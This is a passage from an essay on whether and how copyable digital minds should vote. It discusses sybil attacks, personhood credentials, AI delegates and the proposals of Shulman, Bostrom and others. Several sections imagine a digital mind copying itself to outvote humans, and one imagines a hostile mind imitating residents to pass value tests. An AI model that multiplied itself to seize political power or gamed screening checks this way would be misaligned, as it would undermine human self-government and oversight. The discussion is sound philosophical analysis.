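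This worked because the operators wanted money more than votes. An operator who cared about a decision could have kept his accounts separate and paid for the extra computers, or taken them out of the pool and waited three sessions for their votes to return. The paper found no case of anyone withdrawing accounts to regain votes, but the votes were about the network's software, not a moral question such as slavery. One vote per pool invites the same splitting as the East India Company's rule of one vote per proprietor. The rule also penalizes honest groups. The 411 small pools, which the paper calls family pools, averaged more than four accounts each, so four relatives who shared a computer for convenience gave up three votes.

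### Why a secret ballot doesn't help

A voter who takes a bribe can still vote as she likes in a polling booth, because the buyer can't see her ballot. Cryptographers have tried to give online voters similar protection. Some systems prevent a voter from proving how she voted, so a buyer can't tell whether he got what he paid for. Others require proof that whoever holds the voting key is free to use it as they like, which rules out software that commits the voter to a choice in advance.

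Neither protects a puppet, who may not know that there is a vote. Her operator has the key and can cast the vote himself, so he doesn't need evidence of how she voted. As Ohlhaver and colleagues point out, a proof that somebody has full use of a key doesn't show that it is the right person.

She is also a real person, so deleting her account is an awkward remedy. If she belongs in the electorate, the fairness view gives her a vote, and the operator has taken it. Deleting the account stops him from using that vote but doesn't return it to her.

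### Personhood credentials

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, set out a more general version of the idea. They were mainly worried about AI systems that pose as people online, and they don't favour any particular way of checking who is human. An *issuer*, such as a government or a private organisation, gives people credentials that they can show to websites and other services. Their definition has two requirements:

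- *Credential limits.* An issuer gives each person at most one credential. It checks for duplicates when people enrol, and the credential expires or its holder has to confirm it regularly, to limit theft and transfer.
- *Unlinkable pseudonymity.* A person appears under a different pseudonym at each service. Nobody can connect her pseudonyms through the credential, even if the issuer and the services share everything they know.

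Suppose the town uses such credentials for its poll on cages. A resident shows the issuer her passport once and stores the credential on her phone. When she votes, the phone sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. Here it proves that she has a valid credential not yet used in this poll. If she tries to vote again, her pseudonym matches the one from her first vote and the system rejects the second. In next month's poll on sow stalls she can have a new pseudonym, and nobody can tell that the two votes came from the same resident.

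This would stop a resident from inventing 40 neighbours, without needing a list of who voted for what. But the limit is one credential per person *per issuer*, and Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single one has too much power. A few credentials per person do little harm on a social network trying to keep out large numbers of bots, but they can easily decide a vote. If the town accepts three issuers, and the 40 opponents of cages each get three credentials while the other 60 residents get one, the ban passes by 120 votes to 60. The organisers can't detect this, because unlinkability also hides that three credentials belong to the same person. They can avoid it by accepting a single issuer, but that issuer then decides who gets to vote.

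An issuer in that position could refuse credentials to its opponents. It could also create false ones, and nobody could identify the ballots cast with them. Adler and colleagues discuss both dangers and recommend outside audits. An audit could at least compare the number of credentials with the number of people entitled to one.

Access is also unequal. About 850 million people have no official identification, according to figures the paper cites, so an issuer that relies on passports or identity cards would leave them out. Other tests exclude different people. For example, Idena's sessions now start at 15:00 UTC, which is convenient in Europe but midnight in Tokyo.

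The proposal also warns that if people can rent or lend out their credentials unnoticed, "authentication farms" will appear, in which humans pass the checks on behalf of bots. It recommends keeping the incentives for this small and checking regularly that the original holder still has the credential. Regular checks would not stop an operator who pays the original holder to come back for each one, much as operators on Idena paid people to attend its sessions. Keeping the incentives small is difficult for moral questions, because a voting system can't limit how much people would pay to win a vote about abortion.

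### What exists in 2026

*Clear Human Web* (late 2026) still describes personhood credentials as a concept and framework that nobody has deployed. The largest similar system in use is World, formerly Worldcoin, which scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. By its own count, it has verified about 18 million people, or roughly one in 450 worldwide. Like the 2024 proposal, it uses zero-knowledge proofs and separate pseudonyms, but people must enrol through a single private operator.

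World's founders once presented it as a possible basis for a universal basic income. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports that by June 2026, World's new plan no longer mentioned that goal. Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, had laid off staff and was concentrating on five countries and on business customers. Regulators in several countries, including Spain, Kenya and Brazil, had pushed back against the project. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes further tools for banks.

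This change of direction matters for voting because businesses can accept weaker evidence than an election needs. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* describes three levels of verification that World offered in April 2026. A selfie gives the least assurance, an official document gives more, and the highest level is called "Human". A selfie might be enough for a dating app. Vote organisers would have to require a level that prevents duplicates, and fewer people will have reached it.

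Rechecking people later also requires trust. *BioBind* (2026) compares two of World's methods. In one, the user's own phone checks her face. In the other, still a draft, a closed program in a protected part of a cloud server receives the raw biometric data and signs the result. A stricter check on who is using an account can therefore mean giving the checking system more personal data.

World has also had trouble with account sales. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite 2023 reports that sellers on Chinese websites offered credentials from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, allegedly for $30 each at one point. At that price, the opponents of cages would pay $630 for the 21 extra voters they need. The researchers suspect that this trade is an early stage, and that operators turn to hiring people once a system makes accounts harder to sell.

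### One software delegate per citizen

Software can also take part in a vote without enlarging the electorate. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent as a political delegate. The agent would learn its owner's opinions and values, read every bill and vote as she would want. The owner could decide how much freedom to give the agent and step in whenever she liked. Lavi's aim is direct democracy, which is impractical now because nobody has time to study every law.

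In the town, 100 residents would have 100 delegates and 100 votes. A resident who ran her delegate on a thousand computers would still have one vote, because the vote belongs to her and not to the program. The organisers would still need a reliable roll of residents, which personhood credentials could help them build. Adler and colleagues suggest using these credentials to show that a real person is behind an AI agent, and to reveal when several agents have the same owner. In March 2026 World introduced AgentKit, a product along these lines that lets agents act for verified humans.

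Delegates would also reduce the problem of absentees, who make fake accounts more dangerous. If every resident's delegate votes faithfully, nobody is absent.

But someone who controls the delegates controls the votes without adding a voter. Lavi worries that people could manipulate the delegates through the online sources they read, and suggests letting owners choose those sources. Delegates may also make the same mistake if 70 of the 100 run on one company's model and it misreads a bill. Anyone who values votes as evidence should then give the majority less weight, because the votes are no longer independent.

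Lavi is less worried about privacy, arguing that people care less than they used to about keeping their politics secret, and that they would have less need for secrecy when power is widely shared. This seems too optimistic. A delegate's instructions record how its owner will vote, so an employer or vote buyer could ask to see them and check that the vote will go as agreed, which a secret ballot prevents. A citizen who took a small payment to let someone else write the instructions would be in much the same position as a puppet on Idena.

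Lavi thinks the most serious difficulty is that powerful people would have to set up the system and then give their power away. The paper has no real answer to this beyond the argument that a small chance of success is worth taking.

### Checks that only humans can pass

A delegate only votes on its owner's behalf, but a digital mind with its own interests would want its own vote, and personhood credentials exclude it by design. Adler and colleagues use "person" to mean a human being, and explicitly take no view on whether future AI systems could be moral persons. Their proposal depends on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline. An emulated human brain could not present an iris to the Orb either, even if it thought and felt like the person it came from. A test for a human body cannot settle whether this exclusion is just.

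Idena tests whether a user can solve puzzles, not whether they have a human body, so a digital mind that solved the puzzles would pass. Ohlhaver and colleagues found no sign that software had managed this by May 2022, but they warned that newer AI models might. In August 2022 Idena's developers added noise to the pictures to make them harder for software to recognise. If a digital mind learned to solve the puzzles, the fixed hour would no longer limit it to one account, because a thousand copies could log on at 15:00.

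## A mind that can copy itself and claims the vote

A *digital mind* is a mind that runs on computer hardware, such as an emulated human brain or an AI system with moral status. A *copy* is a running duplicate that starts with the same memories and values. If a digital mind deserves a vote, a copy that thinks and feels in the same way seems to deserve one too. The simplest rule would be *one instance, one vote*, which gives every running copy a full vote. The thousand copies that log on at 15:00 would have a thousand votes. A check for fake identities wouldn't exclude them, because there would be a mind behind every account.

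### The right to copy and the right to vote

Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, describes a clash between the right to reproduce and the right to vote. Calo, a law professor, starts from a case that another law professor, James Boyle, had discussed, in which an AI system announces that it has become self-aware and nobody can disprove it. Calo adds that the system has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, the 1942 decision in which the US Supreme Court called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man". The system claims this right and copies itself, which is the only way it knows to reproduce. The copies want to count towards representation in Congress, and later they ask for the vote. Calo thinks granting both rights to beings that can copy themselves without limit would overwhelm the system of government. He asks which right the law should take away, and leaves the question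 open.

Humans already have the right to reproduce and the right to vote. This does little harm to elections because a child takes eighteen years to reach voting age, costs a great deal to raise, and may well grow up to disagree with her parents. A copy begins with its original's opinions, and it is an adult from its first second, so the reason for making children wait to vote doesn't apply to it. Calo raised a similar problem in The Boston Globe's *robots need civil rights too* (2017), asking whether an AI that produced 10 million versions of itself every second should get a vote for each. He also asked whether a robot born with an adult mind would have to wait 35 years to run for president.

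Calo's either-or is a little too stark. *Skinner* struck down a law for sterilising repeat offenders, which is different from limiting the number of copies a mind can make. The court had no reason to consider whether the right to procreate covers a hundred million offspring in a month.

Withholding the vote wouldn't solve the whole problem either. States get seats in the House of Representatives according to their population, which includes children and others who can't vote. If the census counted copies, a state could gain seats by hosting a large data centre, and its human voters would gain power from residents who had no say. Slaveholding states gained seats this way when the Constitution counted three fifths of the people they enslaved.

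### Twenty-seven doublings

Suppose a mind copies itself once, then both instances copy themselves, and so on. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ instances. Twenty-seven rounds give 134,217,728, enough to outvote 100 million people who all disagree with the original. This takes less than four weeks at one round a day, or a little over a day at one round an hour.

Most votes would need far fewer rounds. If one of the 40 opponents of battery cages is a digital mind, five rounds of copying add 31 voters, ten more than the ban needs for a majority.

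Hardware limits how many copies can run at once, since 134 million copies need 134 million times the computing power of one. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect people to keep building hardware for digital minds as long as the minds' work pays for it. But a copy doesn't need to run for long to vote. Shulman and Bostrom also think it likely that, given enough hardware, digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, a copy that needs one minute of thought to vote would finish in 0.06 seconds. One machine could then run 600,000 copies, one after another, in a ten-hour polling day, and 224 machines could run all 134 million.

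### Modify the vote or regulate the copying

Shulman and Bostrom approach the problem by imagining that humans could also make exact duplicates of themselves. Societies would then probably change their constitutions, they argue, so that elections didn't go to whoever was willing and able to pay for the most "voting-clones". For example, the person who made the duplicates might have to share a vote with them. Likewise, if people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, governments would limit the rate, because otherwise welfare systems would soon go bankrupt.

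They use these cases to test for prejudice. If humans would accept a restriction on themselves, imposing it on digital minds with the same ability need not be discrimination. The test is useful, but its result depends on who is asked. People who don't expect to be copied would readily agree to limit the votes of duplicates, but existing duplicates might not.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

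A mind's copies may not always vote with it, because identical minds can want incompatible things. If a mind wants to be the richest person in town, its copy wants that too, and they become rivals. Bostrom and Shulman point out that copying works differently for goals that don't refer to the agent who has them. A copy of someone who wants the town to ban battery cages wants the same ban. Moral convictions are usually of this kind, so copying is a more dependable way to win a vote on a moral question than a vote on who gets what.

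Regulating creation would restrict reproductive liberty and would be hard to enforce, because anyone with a suitable computer could make copies in private. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to be able to monitor privately owned hardware. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the search.

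Modifying the vote avoids these searches but puts the burden on the copies. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to reduce the incentive to make them. But the copies didn't choose to exist, so they would lose political power because of somebody else's crime. That is a reason to prefer regulating the creation of copies where it works. The law would still need a rule for copies made in secret or in a country that allowed copying.

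A society could also reject both options and keep one vote per instance, with no limit on copying. Shulman and Bostrom point out that democratic principles would then entitle a huge majority of digital minds to political control, including control over property law and welfare payments. Such a majority could vote for a basic income for every adult. Digital minds would probably cost much less to support than humans, so the income could pay for more copies, which would also have votes.

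### What two sides would spend

The competition to buy voting clones is what economists call an *all-pay contest*, in which the loser pays as well as the winner. Shulman and Bostrom don't model this competition, but a simple example shows where it could lead.

Suppose the town's residents are split 50–50 on cages. One organiser on each side can buy copies at £1 each and values winning at £10,000. Each organiser decides how many to buy without seeing the other's choice. The side with more copies wins.

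Neither organiser has a safe number to buy. If one was sure to buy 1,000 copies, the other would buy 1,001. Each could go on outbidding the other until the cost reached £10,000, when it would be better to buy none. But if one side buys none, the other needs only a single copy. The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable. Write V for the value of winning, and suppose that one organiser picks an amount between zero and V at random, with every amount equally likely. If the other spends x, he wins with probability x/V, and his expected gain is

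V × (x/V) − x = 0.

Every amount up to V gives him the same expected gain, so he has no reason to depart from the same random choice. Each side then spends V/2 on average, so together they spend V, the entire value of the prize. In the town's vote among 100 residents, they spend an average of £10,000 on 10,000 copies. Each side still wins half the time, as it would have if nobody had bought copies and the town had tossed a coin to break the tie.

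Cheaper copies don't reduce the waste. At a penny each, the organisers spend the same amount and create a hundred times as many voters.

Both organisers would gain from a ban on copying, since each would then have an even chance of a £10,000 prize without spending anything. This supports Shulman and Bostrom's guess that people would change the rules. But an organiser would prefer the contest if winning were worth more than twice as much to him as to his opponent. If it is worth £100,000 to him and £10,000 to her, he can spend just over £10,000, win for certain and come out nearly £90,000 ahead. Under a ban, his even chance would be worth only £50,000. "Worth" here means what someone is both willing and able to pay, so a rich organiser with mild views can beat a poor one with strong views.

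A real majority offers some protection, but how much depends on the price of a copy. Matching the town's original 60–40 majority costs £20. If a country of 100 million people splits 60–40, matching the lead costs £20 million at £1 a copy, but only £200,000 at a penny.

The price of an extra vote may also fall to nothing. Shulman and Bostrom describe how people could go on making digital minds until the minds' wages only just covered their running costs. At that point, one more copy pays for itself and its vote is free. The supply of free votes would be limited, because a large batch of copies made for an election would push wages down and run at a loss. Even then, the money would not be entirely wasted if the copies did useful work or enjoyed their lives.

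### Whether each copy has its own stake

The fairness view supports a vote for each copy only if each copy is a person with a stake of its own. Shulman and Bostrom discuss two principles against treating copies as lesser beings. Both apply to beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience:

- *Substrate non-discrimination.* If two such beings differ only in the material they run on, they have the same moral status.
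- *Ontogeny non-discrimination.* If they differ only in how they came into existence, they have the same moral status.

The first principle implies that a perfect emulation of a resident matters as much as the resident. The second implies that whether a mind was born or copied makes no difference, even if somebody made the copy to win a vote.

Neither principle gives every copy a vote. Bostrom and Shulman stress that two beings with the same moral status may still deserve different treatment. Children, for example, have full moral status but can't vote. Both principles also compare two beings, so they apply only if there are two. Shulman and Bostrom concede in a footnote that an exact copy might be a new person or the same person running twice.

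The strongest case for giving such a mind a vote is the position it would be in without one. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds around 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her mental abilities match or exceed those of a normal adult. She is subject to laws and social rules, but she can't vote, own property or freely enter into contracts. Bradley and Saad argue that this plausibly wrongs her, because rational agents like her have a significant interest in having a say in the arrangements that affect them. This is close to the principle that everyone subject to the rules should have a vote. They also regard her copies as distinct persons, so the argument should apply to each of them.

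Bradley and Saad don't specify how much say each copy should have, and Emma's history makes that a difficult question. The company tests her, erases her memories and adjusts her mind until she holds the values it wants, and she experiences those values as deeply her own. It then sells many copies of her. If every copy had a vote, each sale would add a vote for the company's values. Pool operators on Idena had to control their members' accounts to control their votes, but Emma's makers could let every copy vote freely and still know the result, so a vote alone would not give her a real say. Bradley and Saad count the company's shaping of her beliefs and goals as a separate wrong, which they call brainwashing.

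How the town keeps hens barely affects copies that run for a fraction of a second on polling day, but they have an enormous stake in whether their maker may delete them. If Bradley and Saad are right that destroying a copy usually wrongs a person, then creating and deleting 600,000 voters in a day is far worse than rigging an election.

Copies that stay are harder to dismiss. Suppose a mind makes 200 copies that settle in the town for good. They can now outvote the 100 original residents on everything. Their agreement with one another is no reason to discount their votes, since 60 humans who agree have 60 votes. But a single agent chose how many of these voters there would be and what they would think. If democracy is about distributing influence justly, as Arrhenius believes, equal votes for the copies give their maker far too much influence. Giving the copies smaller votes would correct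 this, but it would disadvantage 200 people who did nothing wrong. Once the copies exist, somebody has a fair complaint under either rule.

The town could try to avoid the problem by reserving the vote for humans, but Shulman and Bostrom ask whether this would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They consider the reply that communities may favour their own members, and answer that digital minds might be members too. A digital mind that works in the town's offices or factories may have closer ties to the residents than a human stranger on the other side of the world. Restricting the vote to one kind of person also has an uncomfortable precedent in Kansas, where the first election law gave the vote only to white men.

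### Minds that split and merge

In Luisa Rodriguez's interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo bases rights on sentience and interests. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that even an AI system that feels nothing could be a person. They use John Rawls's account, which defines a person by two capacities, one for a sense of justice and one for forming and pursuing an idea of a good life. They don't think today's AI systems have these capacities, but they believe developers may soon be able to build systems that do.

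Such a system could have valid claims on society even if it is unclear how many persons it is. "One person, one vote" assumes that people are separate and persist over time. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that artificial persons could split into many identical copies, merge back into one agent, or restore themselves from a saved version. They ask how many votes such an entity should have in a fair election, but don't offer a number.

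Suppose a digital mind registers on Monday, splits into 1,000 instances on Tuesday morning, votes, and merges back into one that evening. An official would count 1,000 minds at noon on Tuesday but only one on Monday or Wednesday. On the fairness view, one vote seems right, since only one being will live under the result. If the instances never merge and instead lead separate lives, 1,000 votes seem right. The two cases may look the same at noon on Tuesday. They differ in what the instances intend to do next, and Governor Reeder's election judges in Kansas could not establish that kind of fact.

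Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's account may at least exclude the shortest-lived voters. On their account, the capacities that make someone a person belong to an agent over a whole life. They observe that a language model instance that lasts a few minutes could in principle be sentient, but that it is much less clear that it could be a person.

They reject two easy solutions. One is to deny that artificial persons are persons because they are awkward to count, which would ignore the capacities that ground their claims. The other is to apply existing human rights to them unchanged. They want political philosophers to work out new principles for a community of human and artificial persons, and they leave open whether the two should share a constitution.

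The law often draws arbitrary lines, but these may work less well for a digital mind, which may be able to choose which side of a line it falls on. Nothing important happens to people on their eighteenth birthday, yet a voting age of 18 works well enough, partly because a 17-year-old can't make herself 18 before the election. A digital mind can split before the vote if the law counts running instances, or a week earlier if the law counts only instances that have been separate for a week.

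### Fifty-one votes and one opinion

Anyone who values votes as evidence has a clearer answer about copies. The basis for that view is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out, it concerns a majority vote between two options and makes simple assumptions about the voters' competence and independence. Suppose that one option is correct and that an odd number n of people vote. Each picks the correct option with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. The voters are also independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that exactly k of them are right is

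C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Adding this up for every k above n/2 gives the chance that the majority is right. Condorcet's theorem is that this chance rises as n grows and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 65 percent of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98 percent of the time.

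Now suppose that 51 of the 101 voters are exact copies of one mind. They have seen the same evidence and reason in the same way, so they all give the same answer. Because they are a majority, the other 50 votes cannot change the result, and the majority is right exactly when that one mind is right, which is 60 percent of the time.

Counting the copied mind once, alongside those 50, would make the majority right about 93 percent of the time. The extra copies are therefore worse than useless, because their votes drown out 50 independent judgements. A bloc doesn't need to be a majority to do this:

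| Identical copies among 101 voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 11 | 91% |
| 21 | 71% |
| 31 | 61% |
| 51 | 60% |

When a bloc of 31 copies is wrong, the other 70 voters can hardly ever outvote it, because at least 51 of them would have to be right and on average only 42 are.

These figures assume that copies never disagree. They might if chance plays a part in their reasoning, and then asking more of them would help a little. Suppose a mind tends towards the right answer on two thirds of questions and gives it 80 percent of the time. On the other third it tends towards the wrong answer and is right only 20 percent of the time. A majority vote among many copies removes the random errors but keeps the tendency, so it raises overall accuracy from 60 percent to at most about 67 percent, however many copies vote.

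Copying an unusually good judge would slightly improve the vote. If the mind is right 95 percent of the time, so is a bloc of 51 copies, compared with 94 percent for the town when it counts that mind once among 50 ordinary voters. But the town could get the same answer by asking the mind once and following its advice. The town would also need to know beforehand that the mind was a good judge, and an organiser picks a mind to copy because it agrees with him.

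Human voters aren't fully independent either. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. For example, people become better informed partly by learning from the same schools, newspapers and experts, and so they pick up the same errors. Exact copies are the extreme case. If the town discounts their votes for this reason, it should also discount the votes of 51 humans who all follow the same newspaper. Few democrats would accept that, because those 51 people still have to live under the result. The evidence view gives a good reason not to trust a majority of copies, but the copies can still claim a vote on grounds of fairness.

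### Making a wrong right

Under jury theorems, a majority can be mistaken. In their chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the existence of an objectively correct option as the theorems' main metaphysical assumption. Someone who thinks majority opinion makes an act right has no such standard to appeal to.

Suppose the majority decides what is right, and all 100 residents believe it is wrong to experiment on people without their consent. A digital mind that sincerely disagrees moves in and starts copying itself, doubling its numbers each round. The experiments are still wrong after six rounds, when there are 64 instances, but become permissible after the seventh, when 128 instances outnumber the residents. The experiments affect their subjects just as they did before, and nobody has offered a new argument. If one agent can make an act right by copying itself, it is hard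 to believe that majority approval is what makes acts right.

Counting only settled attitudes doesn't obviously exclude the copies. A copy made this morning remembers holding its convictions for years and holds them as firmly as the original.

The best reply is that moral standards depend on a society's practices rather than on a headcount. On this view, consent matters in the town because residents teach their children to respect it, criticise neighbours who don't, and design their hospitals around it. The 127 copies on a server have done none of this, so creating them doesn't change the practice. A relativist can add that the experiments remain wrong by the old community's standards, whatever the new majority thinks.

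This reply avoids the absurd result, but it gives up the claim that majorities make things right, because a vote is then at most rough evidence of the town's practices. It also only delays the manufacturer. If the copies stay for twenty years, raise the town's children and run its hospitals, those practices will change, and the relativist will have to say that the experiments have become permissible there.

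## Voting rules proposed for copies

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls "one AI instance, one vote" the most obvious way to represent digital minds, but notes that it would give most of the power to whoever copies fastest. Writers have suggested several alternatives, which can all be tested on one case. In a town of 99 humans and one digital mind, residents are split 60–40 against a ban on battery cages. The digital mind supports the ban, and a week before the vote it makes 50 copies of itself.

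| Rule | For the ban | Against |
|---|---|---|
| One instance, one vote | 90 | 60 |
| An original and its copies share one vote | 40 | 60 |
| Copies wait 18 years for a vote | 40 | 60 |
| Copies get a vote once they differ enough from the original | 40 | 60 |
| Each resident may make only one new mind | 41 | 60 |
| Illegally made copies have no vote | 40 | 60 |
| Humans always hold 90% of the voting power | 45.5% | 54.5% |
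| No AI system may vote | 39 | 60 |

Under every rule except the first, the cages stay this week. Those rules give different results later, once the digital mind has had time to adapt to the rule and its copies have begun to live separate lives.

### Sharing one vote

*Vote sharing* divides one vote among an original and its copies. Shulman and Bostrom imagine this change for humans who could duplicate themselves. A participant in *Ideas wanted*, a 2013 discussion of democracy among emulated human minds on the web forum LessWrong, worked out a fuller version in which everyone who has a vote today keeps it, and anyone who makes a copy, "electronic or flesh", divides their voting power with it. The total voting power never grows, so if copies hold their originals' opinions, the balance of votes changes only when somebody changes their mind.

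In the town, the 51 instances share one vote equally, so making another thousand would not increase their combined vote. The rule also suits people who value votes as evidence, because it counts one mind's judgement only once.

The digital mind could get round a rule that copies share one vote by building 50 new minds instead, with different memories and personalities but the same opinion of battery cages. If each new mind has a full vote, the ban passes 90–60. The town could then require every maker to share its vote with every mind it makes, copied or not. But a company has no vote to share, so the minds it built would have no vote either.

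Vote sharing also lets someone take away most of a digital mind's vote by copying it. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a digital mind could be copied against its will. Suppose that 21 of the 60 opponents of the ban were digital, and that a supporter stole their files, made 50 copies of each and kept the copies from voting. Each original would have 1/51 of a vote, so the 21 would have 0.41 votes between them. Together with the other 39 opponents, they would have 39.41 votes, and the ban would pass with 40. The town could let victims of theft keep their full vote and give the stolen copies votes of their own. But a mind could then gain votes by deliberately leaving its files unguarded so that someone would copy them, and reporting a theft.

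The words "or flesh" would extend the rule to children. Suppose voters leave their voting power to their children in equal shares, and people marry into families of the same size as their own. After three generations, someone from a line of only children would have 27 times the voting power of someone whose ancestors had three children each. Few people would accept that, because a child soon has a life separate from her parents'.

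In twenty years the town's 51 instances might have different jobs, friends and opinions. If they still shared one vote, they would be a third of the town's 150 residents but have 1 percent of its votes. On the fairness view, that would seriously wrong 51 people who live under the town's laws. Only the original ever had a full vote and chose to divide it.

### Making copies wait

Another participant in the 2013 discussion suggested giving copies a vote only after they have had time to diverge from the original. Someone compared this to childhood, since parents can teach their values to their children but have to wait 18 years before the children can vote.

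An 18-year wait works for children partly because people have so few of them. Suppose a digital mind and all its copies double their numbers every year. After t years there are 2ᵗ instances, and the number old enough to vote is

2ᵗ⁻¹⁸.

The ban needs 21 extra votes. Without a waiting period, the mind has 31 extra votes after five years. A waiting period delays this by 18 years, to year 23, but the mind's votes still double every year from then on. By that time there are also about 8.4 million instances, only 32 of which can vote.

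A cap on how many voters each original can add per year would be more effective. If only one copy a year could qualify, the digital mind would need 21 years to pass the ban, however quickly it multiplied. However, the cap would also prevent most of its copies from ever voting.

The law would also have to specify whether a copy's age is counted in calendar years or in years the copy has experienced. A copy running at a thousand times human speed experiences 18 years in less than a week. If the law counts calendar years, the mind can save 50 copies to a disk and start them up on polling day 18 years later. Storing them would cost almost nothing, and they would vote exactly as they would have on the day they were made. To prevent this, the law could require copies to have been running for 18 calendar years. They would then have to support themselves in the town, which would make them more like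 the settlers in Kansas than like the East India Company's nominees.

Even a waiting period before copies can vote might not make them independent. A critic in *Ideas wanted* objected that a maker could design minds that don't diverge, and that such minds would have an evolutionary advantage. The reply was that a wait would at least stop people from multiplying just before an election and merging soon after. That is true, and it may be enough for an electorate that fears only last-minute copying.

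Fast copies lose the most. A copy running at a thousand times human speed would experience 18 calendar years without a vote as 18,000 years. Someone in the same discussion asked whether a mind running at ten times human speed should have ten votes, since it would experience a four-year government as lasting 40 years. Another participant pointed out that speed costs money, so this would give the rich more power.

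### Requiring copies to differ from the original

If time matters only because it lets copies diverge, the town could try to measure divergence directly. The participant who suggested the waiting period thought such a test would be too easy to cheat. Suppose a copy gets a full vote if it answers at least 20 out of 100 questions differently from its original. The digital mind could give each copy new tastes in music and food without changing its opinion of battery cages. All 50 copies would then get full votes, and the ban would pass.

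Adding the question about cages to the test is worse, because a copy could then improve its chance of getting a vote by disagreeing with its original about cages, and the examiners would be helping to choose the result. One participant in the discussion remarked that a government that specifies how new minds must differ, so that they will vote differently, might as well set the policy itself. Testing whether copies share the existing population's values has the same defect, and a mind with hostile aims could learn to pass by imitating a typical resident.

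A subtler version would give no individual test and would discount groups of voters who think alike. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent answers a group's answers are worth. If the group has n members and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The correlation ρ among 51 identical copies is 1, so together they count as one vote. To pass the ban, they would have to count as more than 21, which requires a correlation below about 0.03. This protection can fail because human voters are correlated too. If the correlation is 0.1 within each human camp, the 60 opponents of the ban count as 8.7 votes and the 39 human supporters count as 8.1. The digital mind and its copies add 1 vote in support, so the ban passes by 9.1 to 8.7, even though 60 of the town's original 100 residents oppose it.

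The town could apply the discount only to copies, but that would penalise a copy that has thought about battery cages for years with an open mind and reached the same conclusion as its original.

### Permits and bonds

The town could leave its voting rules unchanged and instead limit the creation of new minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a government could issue reproduction permits by quota or require prospective parents to deposit a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs.

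Suppose every resident gets one permit. The digital mind can then make one copy, and the ban fails 41–60. But if the 39 human supporters of the ban sell or give it their permits, it can make 40 copies, and the ban passes 80–60. Making permits non-transferable wouldn't help, since each supporter could use her own permit to order a copy of the digital mind. Equal permits preserve the original majority only if both sides use them at the same rate. If the 60 opponents also order minds that agree with them, the ban fails 80–120. Opponents who would rather use their permits to have children have to wait 18 years for the votes, and the children may support the ban.

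A bond is a weaker limit, because the maker gets the money back. Suppose the bond is £10,000 per mind and the maker could otherwise earn 5 percent a year on the money. Creating 21 voters takes a deposit of £210,000 but costs only £10,500 a year in lost earnings. A rich organiser could easily afford that, while a poor digital mind who wanted a single copy for company might not be able to afford one deposit.

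There is a good case for bonds even if they do little for elections, because they help ensure that new minds have good enough lives. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the law has to ensure this, since companies and states that produce digital minds may have none of the sympathy that parents normally feel for their children.

Limits on creation also have to account for minds that people make without permission. One participant in *Ideas wanted* predicted that under licensing, either unlicensed copies would become a huge majority without rights, or the government would have to give every copy full rights once it existed and brutally repress an underworld of copiers to prevent more. The participant compared licensing to copyright and thought that enforcing it would end free software and any hardware outside government control.

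### Penalties for illegal copying

Bostrom and Shulman suggest giving illegally made copies less political power, which punishes the copies. Someone in the 2013 discussion proposed punishing the maker instead. Anyone who made an illegal copy would lose their own rights, property and titles, and the copy would receive them. The copy would then not be a slave, and the maker would have a strong reason not to create it.

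This proposal would deter a mind that wants to be rich. It would be much less of a deterrent to a mind that wants to ban battery cages, because the copy wants the same ban and will cast the maker's vote for it. With 50 copies, the proposal amounts to vote sharing that excludes the original, so each copy has 1/50 of a vote and the count stays at 40–60. A critic added that an emulated mind has no reason, before it copies itself, to care more about the original than about the copy, and that someone who made 100 copies would leave each with a hundredth of their property, which might be too little to live on. The proposal's supporter conceded that it would not stop anyone from designing minds to be servile.

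Most punishments work because people mind what happens to them. Bostrom and Shulman note that such threats would not deter minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal, and that the law might have to penalise the group's goal or the minds' creators instead. In the town, that could mean suspending any vote on a ban for ten years if someone makes illegal copies to win it.

That would hurt the digital mind on the issue it cares about most, but it would also hurt the hens and the 39 humans who support the ban and did nothing wrong. A farmer who expects to lose the next vote could also exploit it by secretly paying for 50 copies of a supporter and reporting the crime, which would let him keep his cages for another ten years.

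### A guaranteed share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise over resources, so that digital minds don't take everything once they outnumber humans. If digital minds get 99.99 percent of a vastly richer world, the remaining 0.01 percent may still give humans more than 90 percent of what they could want from it. In their later propositions, they suggest that existing humanity should control a significant fraction of resources, for example 10 percent.

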